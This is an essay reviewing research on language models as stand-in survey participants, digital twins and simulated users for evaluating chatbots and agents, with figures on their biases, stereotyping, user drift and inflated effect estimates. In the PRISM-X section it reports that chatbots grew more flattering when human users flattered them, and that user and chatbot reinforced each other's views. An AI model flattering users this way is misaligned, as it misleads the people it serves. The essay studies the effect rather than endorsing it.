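Researchers can tell a language model to play someone who would never volunteer for a study, such as an attacker. This makes models appealing as stand-ins for the people whom trials miss, but researchers have too few real attackers to check simulated ones against. They have therefore mostly tested simulated participants on surveys and experiments that ordinary adults have also completed.

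### From a demographic prompt to a digital twin

The simplest silicon subject is a language model prompted with a paragraph describing a person. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated the participants in a climate experiment from details such as age, country, education, household possessions and politics. One prompt described a 39-year-old American man who had a college education, owned a washing machine and rated himself 87 out of 100 for conservatism on social issues. Writing such a prompt for every participant gives a simulated sample with the same make-up as the human one.

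The prompt for a digital twin is much longer. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to over 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which had taken people nearly two and a half hours to answer. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used interviews as well. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, asking for their life story and following up on their answers. The researchers then put each transcript into a prompt and told the model to imitate the person interviewed.

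Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on people's answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this with 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments.

### Early results and the human ceiling

Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularised the idea by giving GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American survey respondents and arguing that it could reproduce the views of different groups. John Horton proposed that economists treat a model as a simulated economic agent and test experiments on it before paying human participants. Gati Aher and colleagues simulated whole samples of participants in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022). Their models reproduced established findings from three experiments, including the ultimatum game and Milgram's obedience study. The fourth experiment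 tested the "wisdom of crowds", in which individual guesses vary widely but their average is close to the truth, but the people simulated by the larger models tended to know the answer.

Park and colleagues first reported in 2024 that their simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. People's agreement with themselves is a human ceiling, the fair standard for a simulator. The researchers have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. On a long-running American questionnaire, the General Social Survey, people repeated 79.5% of their own answers. The simulations did as follows:

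| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched the person's | Share of the human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. The demographic prompts barely improved on the 75%. Interviews and survey answers did help, except in economic games played for real money, where no simulation was reliably closer to people's choices than the sample average was.

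### Predicting the results of experiments

In an experiment, researchers usually care more about the difference between conditions than about any one person's answer. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on national samples of Americans. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85. A version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

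However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. A correlation doesn't reveal this kind of error. If three warnings reduce reliance on a chatbot by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1 and the ranking is right, even though every predicted effect is twice the real one.

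The *Nature* paper also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled experts. The megastudies may be the better guide for a company choosing among 20 warnings, because similar warnings probably have similar effects, which makes them harder to rank than interventions from unrelated experiments.

Ziyan Cui and colleagues ran a broader test of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on 156 studies in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But as Hullman and colleagues point out, the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

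These figures mean that a significant result from silicon subjects may be almost no evidence that an effect exists. Suppose a company tests 100 warnings on silicon subjects, and 50 of the warnings work on real people. At Cui and colleagues' highest rates, about 40 of the working warnings and 41 of the useless ones would produce significant results. The comparison is rough, because each rate is the highest among several models, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect real effects.

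Cui and colleagues also found that the reproduction rate fell from 77% to 42% on sensitive topics. According to *The AI interviewer*, an earlier version of their study found that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Researchers need to measure interactions to learn whether a warning works better on novices than on daily users, so silicon subjects may be a poor way to look for such differences.

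### Testing digital twins on new questions

Peng and colleagues invited the people behind their digital twins to take part in 19 new studies on topics such as sharing misinformation and online privacy. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the person's answers, the twins averaged 0.748. Silicon subjects with only demographic information scored 0.746, and the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

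The twins were only slightly better than demographic prompts at telling people apart. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for the prompts. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they compared each person's answers across many questions. A simulation will do well on that measure if it predicts that most people own phones and few own yachts, even with no information about the individual. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which is a better test of whether a twin can predict who will trust a chatbot.

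The twins' average answer to a question typically differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about the error expected from surveying only ten people. Adding more twins would not reduce the error the way surveying more people would, because the twins share the same bias.

Peng and colleagues identified five distortions. The twins were too similar to one another, relied on demographic stereotypes, matched educated and well-off people better than others, were too rational, and leaned towards certain views, including some about technology. They were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than people were and found targeted advertising less intrusive, so a simulated survey could make the public look more comfortable with AI than it is.

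Newer models did not fix these problems. Peng and colleagues tried several alternatives, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and still got the best overall results from GPT-4.1.

### Uniform and stereotyped answers

Models often stay too close to their default answer when given information about a person. The digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of answers from demographic prompts was 70% of the human figure, and adding interviews and survey answers raised it to 87%.

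Simulating participants with language models can make common behaviour almost disappear. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used a vaccination scenario that tests whether people would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. Typically, about 45% of people refuse the vaccine, but digital twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max refused it 0.2% of the time. A similar simulation of medical chatbot users could lead researchers to conclude that hardly anyone rejects good advice.

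Low variation also exaggerates effects when researchers measure them in standard deviations. If a simulation gets the difference between two groups right but has 70% of the human standard deviation, the effect will look 1.4 times its true size. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues simulated, the median overestimate was much larger, at a factor of 8.2 with demographic prompts and 4.9 with interviews and survey answers.

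Such errors make it dangerous to plan studies using simulations. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A researcher who overestimated an effect by a factor of 4.9 would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed, for example 100 instead of 2,400.

When silicon subjects do differ from one another, they often follow group stereotypes. In Park and colleagues' study, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 in the human sample and 0.57 among silicon subjects given demographic prompts. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins estimated American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins exaggerated differences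 between groups and made some answers nearly universal.

The *Nature* paper, by contrast, found slightly more accurate predictions for Republicans, according to Bickley. The two findings are compatible because one concerns opinions and the other concerns responses to experimental treatments, and a model can be wrong about a group's opinions but still predict how a message will change them.

Stereotypes can also affect decisions about real people. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) gives the example of a city that simulates its residents before deciding how to contact them. If the simulated conservatives all prefer paper forms, planners might cut back on digital outreach to real conservatives, many of whom would have used it.

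### Answers that are too accurate or already known

Language models have more factual knowledge than most of the people they simulate, and it tends to show in their answers. Zhang and Ma repeated a classic test of anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence people's estimates. One question was how many countries there are in Africa. Twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, 99.95% of the time, so an anchor could have almost no effect on their estimates.

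This is a serious limitation for studies of whether people notice a chatbot's mistakes. A silicon subject may reject a false claim because the model already has the correct information. Recent models in Carro and colleagues' study, for example, needed little help from the debates. The problem may be shrinking in some newer models. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects Zhang and Ma looked for, while two earlier DeepSeek models each reproduced 7. But Gemma 4, also recent, reproduced only 5.

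Giving a model more information about a person doesn't necessarily make its simulation of them more accurate. In Park and colleagues' economic games, simulated players came closer than real people to making the choices that earn the most money. Adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt made no measurable difference.

An experiment may also appear in a model's training data. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known version of the experiment but not in a new version. Reproducing the results of famous experiments is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the result of a new one.

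Memorised results can't explain all of GPT-4's success, though. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended. But researchers will find it increasingly hard to keep test studies out of training. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) used 63 of the studies in Cui and colleagues' collection to train a model, so those studies can no longer be used to test it fairly.

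### When the treatment changes the person

Showing a human participant a warning can't change their age, upbringing or past habits. A language model simulating a participant is given only a short description and fills in the rest from the conversation, including the treatment, so the warning can change any of these traits that the description leaves out.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may start playing a serious athlete. If the coach speaks more generally, it may play someone less active. A difference in satisfaction between the two conversations could then come from the coaches or from the model having played two different men.

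Let $x$ stand for the traits that the prompt leaves open. The average outcome under treatment $a$ is

$$E[Y\mid a]=\sum_x E[Y\mid a,x]\,P(x\mid a)$$

In a randomised human experiment, $P(x\mid a)$ is the same in every condition, apart from chance. In a simulation, it may not be. Suppose careful users check 80% of a chatbot's claims, careless users check 20%, and a warning has no effect on either. If the model plays a careful user in 40% of conversations without the warning and 60% with it, the checking rates will be

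$$0.4(0.8)+0.6(0.2)=44\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.6(0.8)+0.4(0.2)=56\%$$

The warning would appear to increase checking by 12 points, although it changes nobody's behaviour. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the model fills in the person's traits after processing the warning.

Lin and colleagues looked for drift by asking about traits that the treatment could not have changed. In one experiment, an AI agent either praised or criticised a book, and the simulated user said how likely they were to read it. In separate copies of the conversation, the researchers asked about the user's race, citizenship and politics. The answers often depended on whether the agent had praised or criticised the book. The researchers found drift in models including Qwen3-30B, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though the amount varied widely.

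To reduce drift, the researchers took traits that the model had invented and wrote them into the prompt for both conditions. Details such as income and education sometimes made drift worse at first, while religion and questions closely related to the topic generally helped more. As they added details, the estimated effects changed and then levelled off, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. An estimate that has levelled off can still be wrong, since no prompt can specify everything about a person.

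### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers often judge a simulation by how closely its answers resemble people's. Li and Ji argue that this resemblance can't establish whether the simulation gets treatment effects right, because an effect is the difference between two sets of answers.

For example, suppose 50% of people check a chatbot's advice without a warning and 52% check it with one. A simulation that gives 70% and 72% is 20 points too high on both figures but gets the warning's effect exactly right. One that gives 53% and 49% is only 3 points off on each, but it makes a helpful warning look harmful.

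Li and Ji tested how much this matters using an experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to none. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and effort on a task that led to trees being planted. Li and Ji simulated every participant with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, then compared the results with those of two ordinary regression models.

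The language models' predictions of individual people's scores were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, only slightly more than the regressions' 23 to 24. But their estimates of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the realism of the models' answers was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of their estimated effects (correlation 0.10).

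Li and Ji also chose prompts as a researcher would before seeing any experimental results, by checking how well each one reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention. The most realistic prompt, which included the answers of six similar people, made the predicted effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that told the model to reason about the person's values made the predicted effects more accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations, but a researcher judging prompts only by realism would not have consistently chosen it.

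Part of the problem was that the simulated participants acted on their beliefs more consistently than real people did. The correlation between belief in climate change and effort on the tree-planting task was 0.11 in the human data and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's data, and the prompt about values raised it to 0.75. The prompt that gave the best effects therefore made the relationship between beliefs and actions less realistic. Simulated chatbot users might similarly be too likely to check a chatbot's answers after becoming more sceptical of it.

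The study used small models that are now well behind the best ones, and all its experiments were about climate change. In Park and colleagues' study, adding information about each person made both the answers and the effect sizes more accurate, so the two can improve together. This is consistent with Li and Ji's argument that evidence that one is accurate is not evidence that the other is.

Two other common checks have similar weaknesses. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* found that asking people whether a simulation seems realistic can reward familiar stereotypes. Repeating a simulation shows only whether its results are stable. Steffen Jahn and colleagues gave a survey about meat alternatives to people and to simulated respondents based on ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the simulated samples became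 good at matching one another but not as good at matching people.

### The case for simulation

Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argue for simulation in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), citing results such as those of Hewitt and Park. In an article from Stanford (2025), Anthis says that society is changing quickly and social scientists need tools that can keep up. Speed is especially relevant to AI safety, where a new model may replace the one in a study before the study ends.

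Defenders can also point out that without a simulation, researchers often have to guess. Nobody will run a human experiment on each of 200 possible warnings. If GPT-4 predicts effects about as well as pooled human forecasters, researchers can use it to help choose which warnings to test properly. Bickley notes that the model's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

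The evidence comes from field experiments as well as surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested models on 276 experiments in real-world settings and reported an accuracy of about 78%, with weaker results on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms.

Some results have improved with larger models or better data. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a small version of Qwen 2.5 reproduced three of nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, while a version about ten times larger reproduced seven. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned a model, which brought its predictions 36% closer to people's answers in studies it had not seen. Park and colleagues raised accuracy on the General Social Survey to 75.2% by fine-tuning a model on other participants' interviews and answers, compared with 62.2% when they used demographic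 information instead. Better simulation may therefore still depend on collecting more data from people.

A comparison that seems to favour models can also be easier than it looks. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But suppose 70% of people prefer one story. A model that always picks the majority's favourite will match 70% of people, while two randomly chosen people will agree only

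$$0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$$

of the time. Such a model would be useful for finding out what most people want, but it would know nothing about the other 30%.

### Choosing what to test on people

Using language models as participants is easiest to justify when a human experiment will follow. Hullman and colleagues describe this approach as simulating first and validating afterwards. For example, a company with 30 possible warnings could simulate responses to all of them, then test the most promising warnings on people.

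The company should include some messages that should have no effect, such as a notice about the chatbot's opening hours. If simulated users become much more careful after reading the notice, their response to a real warning means little. Li and Ji ran a similar check by reversing the persuasive content of their climate interventions. The models' predictions of attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but predictions of behaviour did not. The company could also ask simulated users about their past habits after each warning, since any systematic difference in their answers would be a sign of drift.

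The human experiment should include a few randomly chosen warnings that did badly in the simulation. Otherwise, the company wouldn't find out whether any of them work on people. With human results for both high-ranked and low-ranked warnings, it could also estimate how far to trust the simulated ranking next time, or use a statistical correction to combine the human and simulated results.

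## Using language models as users in conversation

A simulated user exchanges several messages with a chatbot, unlike a silicon subject, which only answers a question. The user's first message shapes the chatbot's reply, which shapes the user's next message, so a small difference from human behaviour can grow as the conversation goes on.

### How a simulated conversation works

Researchers run two models, the system under test and a simulated user. The system under test receives only the conversation, as it would after release. The simulated user also receives a prompt containing a goal and often a persona. A program passes messages between the two until the simulated user outputs an end marker or the conversation reaches a maximum length.

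τ-bench, a popular benchmark for customer-service agents, works this way. The simulated user might have to return an air purifier, while the agent can look up and change orders in a shop's database. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state. According to Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, the prompt tells the simulated user to reveal information gradually and to stop only when the goal is satisfied.

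Some prompts also describe how the user behaves. One in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a typical user who sometimes makes mistakes and minimises effort. This role can be hard for a model to play, because developers have trained it to be the assistant. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT models stayed in character better when the chat history labelled the simulated user's messages as the assistant's.

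### Simulated patients

In the medical-advice trial by Bean and colleagues, people read one or two of ten invented cases. They listed the conditions they had considered and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full cases directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time.

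The transcripts suggest that information got lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users began with only part of the necessary information, and only 7 of these users mentioned more symptoms later. People also left correct suggestions out of their final answers, which is understandable because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of the suggestions were correct.

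Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using the models.

The error is large enough to reverse the study's conclusion. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group succeeded. A developer who compared simulated patients with this control group would conclude that chatbots help people identify their condition, when real people did worse with them. Adding a simulated control group might not solve the problem, because a model playing a patient without a chatbot may already be able to identify the condition.

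The simulation was also a poor guide to which cases people would find difficult. If a case that was 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people, a graph of one against the other would have a slope of 1. For naming conditions, the slopes for the three chatbots were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. For choosing a course of action, they ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. Each slope is based on ten cases, so these estimates are imprecise.

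More simulated conversations would not have helped much. Each combination of chatbot and case had ten simulated patients, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. All ten came from the same model with the same prompt, so their answers were closer to repeated answers from one person than to answers from ten people.

### An index of how closely simulators resemble people

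*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 crowdworkers play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

They summarised the results in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they ask for or express clarification, and how they react to errors. Each behavioural score is an average over several measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If the simulator's value on a measure is $M$ and the human value is $H$, the score for that measure is

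$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7.

The fifth score compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent. The sixth compares how often the agent succeeded with each, after grouping tasks by difficulty. For a human ceiling, the researchers compared separate groups of crowdworkers with one another. The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1:

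| Part of the index | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

Communication style accounts for about 42% of the gap between the best simulator and people, and the agent's success rate for about 4%. The style score includes how often users type a dash. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the index for predicting how often an agent will succeed. GPT-4o scored lower than DeepSeek-V3.1 overall (71.2) but came closer to people on the agent's success rate (90.4).

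The agent did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with crowdworkers and up to 77.8% with simulators. In one task, about an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the user, replied in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

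"Success" here means passing the benchmark's automatic check, which is not the same as satisfying the customer. Crowdworkers considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. But simulators' ratings were no substitute for those of crowdworkers. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's length.

### How results vary with the simulator and the person

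The choice of simulator can affect test scores as much as the choice of agent. *Lost in Simulation* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was always the agent and one of four models simulated the user. The agent's success rate on 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, the simulators alone could produce a nine-point gap between their scores.

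The researchers then recruited people for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The agent had succeeded on these tasks with a simulated user 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the level. Its average with simulated users was therefore 50%, close to its average of 45.2% with participants in the United States. But the simulated rates were wrong by an average of 15.1 points, and the errors partly cancelled out because some rates were too low and others too high. For example, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks with a simulated rate of 0%, and with 39.0% on those with a simulated rate of 60%.

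Some of the error on the hardest tasks is probably luck. Each simulated rate came from only five conversations, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will produce five failures in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). Running the simulator again would have raised some of those zeros. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%.

The agent also succeeded more often with White speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of conversations) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% compared with 33.4%), but that comparison included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among adults under 35, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria,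 and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

The simulated success rates were wrong by an average of 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The simulation produced a single set of results for everyone, so a company relying on it would not have learned that its agent served one group worse.

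Conversations with simulated users also failed in different ways from those with people. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the user was usually responsible. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on making the agent carry out clear requests more accurately, even though customers mainly needed help making their requests clear.

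### Getting the ranking right and individuals wrong

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from an earlier study to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was a standard model, one had extra training on preferences pooled from the earlier study, one had training tailored to each participant, and one had a prompt describing the participant. Participants talked to all four about a topic of their choice and ranked them, then did the same with conversations about their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing.

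The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and own description of their values and of how AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's real conversations and ranked the chatbots. In another, it held its own conversations first. The results for individuals were:

| Source of the predicted ranking | Picked the person's favourite | Agreement with the person's ranking (−1 to 1) |
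|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings of the chatbots | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The last row is the human ceiling. It is probably higher than it would be if people had come back a week later, because they rated and ranked the chatbots in the same session, but the simulated users were still far below it. The study's estimates imply that the most popular chatbot was the favourite about 33% of the time, so naming it for everyone would have been right slightly more often than the simulated users that held their own conversations.

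Averaged over everyone, the simulated and human results for the four chatbots had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the version. This is encouraging for a developer who only wants to know which chatbot is most popular. But four chatbots are a small sample, and the simulated users who read people's conversations reversed the order of the top two, which were nearly tied in the human results.

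This contrast arises partly because some errors cancel out in an average. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the chatbot listed first in its prompt as the best 44.9% of the time, and the one listed last only 7.2% of the time. People showed only a slight preference for the last position. Because the researchers randomised the order, this bias favoured every chatbot equally often and barely affected the overall ranking, but it made many predictions about individuals wrong. A fixed order could have made the overall ranking wrong too.

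The simulated users also favoured well-worn debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while people brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent news. Simulated conversations varied much less than human ones, especially when the topic was emotional wellbeing. A developer could therefore run thousands of simulated conversations without testing the subjects on which a chatbot is most likely to do harm.

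Conversations with real and simulated users also developed differently. When a person flattered the chatbot or agreed with it too readily, its next reply tended to be more flattering, and the person then tended to become more flattering too. Simulated users were much more flattering from the start, but when they became even more flattering, the chatbot tended to become less so. A developer who tests only with simulated users could therefore miss conversations in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's views.

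### Why simulated users are too easy to help

A simulated user has the whole scenario in its prompt, in clear written language, whereas a person may have to remember a detail, look it up or realise that it matters. Simulated users therefore tend to provide complete information early, so the chatbot doesn't have to ask for it.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared simulated users with 1,000 real conversations from public chat logs, in areas ranging from health to job applications. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while six simulators based on ordinary models wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also gave more praise and revealed more about themselves. Giving them a persona relevant to the task made them reveal even more, and so made them less like real users.

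Developers also train ordinary models to be patient and polite. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), people had more than 4,000 conversations about buying clothes, each with either a good shopping assistant or a deliberately confusing one. People became frustrated with the confusing assistant, but a simulator that had only instructions about how to behave stayed polite and patient.

Models may also be too competent to make the mistakes people make. In *ChatBench* (2025), GPT-4o simulated people answering questions with the help of AI. It reached the correct answer far more often than people did, and there were too many questions that every simulated user got right.

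Simulated users give up less readily than real ones. Chen studied 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and real customers, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of these conversations, Chen gave a simulator the conversation so far and asked for the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages. Among customers who did not buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated customers were more likely to keep considering the offer.

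Chen concludes that simulators fail specifically with people who will walk away, but even a perfect simulator would seem to have this problem. Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations so far, and 50 are about to refuse and leave while the other 50 are about to ask the price and eventually buy. Nothing in the conversations distinguishes the two groups, so a perfect simulator will refuse half the time in both. It will appear to understate resistance by half among the customers who leave and to overstate it among those who buy.

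This can't explain why Chen's simulated customers were too interested on average. But when Chen told the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested, the average error fell to about a fifth of its previous size, and the simulator began to underestimate the interest of eventual buyers. Chen takes this as evidence that the instruction failed, but a more realistic simulator would produce the same result, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen suggests.

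### Better prompts and stronger models

Other attempts to fix simulators with a prompt have had mixed results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. The model became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and showed no more emotion. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

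Models can also exaggerate the behavior they are told to show. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *RealUserSim* that simulators told to be an angry customer, for example, could add stage directions such as "sniffling", and that the same instruction affected models very differently.

Stronger models are not reliably better at simulating users. Newer GPT models tended to score higher on the User-Sim Index, but other model families showed no dependable pattern. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 matched real users' goals, feedback and emotions better than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, but wrote even longer messages. These mixed results make sense if each generation mainly improves at being an assistant. A stronger model can more closely follow instructions about how to behave, but it also knows more that the person it is playing does not.

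### Simulators trained on real conversations

Another approach is to train a model to write the user's side of real conversations, as *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) did with a small model called UserLM. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, UserLM was the closest to real users overall. Its mix of feedback differed from that of real users by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, while the ordinary models differed by 25 to 45. UserLM had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data.

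On τ-bench tasks, however, UserLM scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. It sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as a customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with each of four specialised simulators, including UserLM, than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions, so a lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is more realistic.

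*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents UserLM-2.0, a successor meant to overcome this weakness. Its training includes rewards for ending conversations appropriately and for fooling a second model trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones. The researchers retrain the second model regularly so that the simulator can't keep fooling it in the same way.

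Simulated users can match people's writing style and still converse differently. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes simulated participants who learned the board game Othello with an AI assistant. Adding 14 examples of human messages to the prompt raised the similarity between their writing style and people's from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. The simulated participants still referred to exact board positions more often than people did, and reproduced only some of the patterns in the human conversations. The researchers therefore tested their explanation by replaying real people's messages to the assistant.

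*MIMESIS* (2026) is meant to capture users' reasons as well as their style. Its training data include people's own explanations of why they sent a message and how they understood the chatbot's last reply. Before each message, the simulator writes a thought that the chatbot doesn't see.

Zhu and colleagues turned the chat logs of 7,275 users into profiles, without training a new model. Each profile contained instructions such as "repeat words for emphasis" and examples from the user's own messages. A model judged whether a simulated conversation matched the real person's on five aspects of behaviour. Profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile, while the average for the other four aspects rose from 7% to 33%.

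Some of this improvement may come from giving the simulator information about the conversation it had to reproduce. In a quarter of the tests, the user's only conversation was the one being tested, and the researchers removed all the quoted examples but kept instructions derived from that conversation. When they added profiles to simulators on τ-bench, the agent's success rate fell by about three points on average, but it rose in 3 of 12 comparisons. They did not run these tasks with people, so it isn't clear whether the profiles made the success rates more accurate.

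There is better evidence that training helps simulators react to an unfamiliar system. Meshi and Goldman tested one simulator trained on people's conversations with the good shopping assistant and another that saw relevant examples of them. Neither had seen anyone use the bad assistant, yet both became noticeably more frustrated with it. This matters for safety testing because a new chatbot may fail in ways that no earlier user encountered. But an automatic detector recognized nearly all the simulated conversations as simulated, including those from the trained simulator.

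In *ChatBench*, training GPT-4o on real conversations brought its pattern of successes and mistakes closer to people's on questions it had not seen. Researchers who want similar results for medical advice will probably need conversations about medical advice. Liu and colleagues found that even UserLM imitated users badly in some areas. For example, it left out the past clients and coworkers that real users mention when working on a job application.

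### Who the "real users" were

The people in most of these comparisons were also stand-ins. The medical-advice trial and both τ-bench studies mainly used crowdworkers with assigned roles, and Meshi and Goldman paid contractors to shop as if they intended to buy something. Participants in *PRISM-X* chose what to discuss, but they were paid to talk to four chatbots at once for at least two minutes. A simulator that reached the human ceiling of 92.7 on the User-Sim Index would behave like a crowdworker playing a customer.

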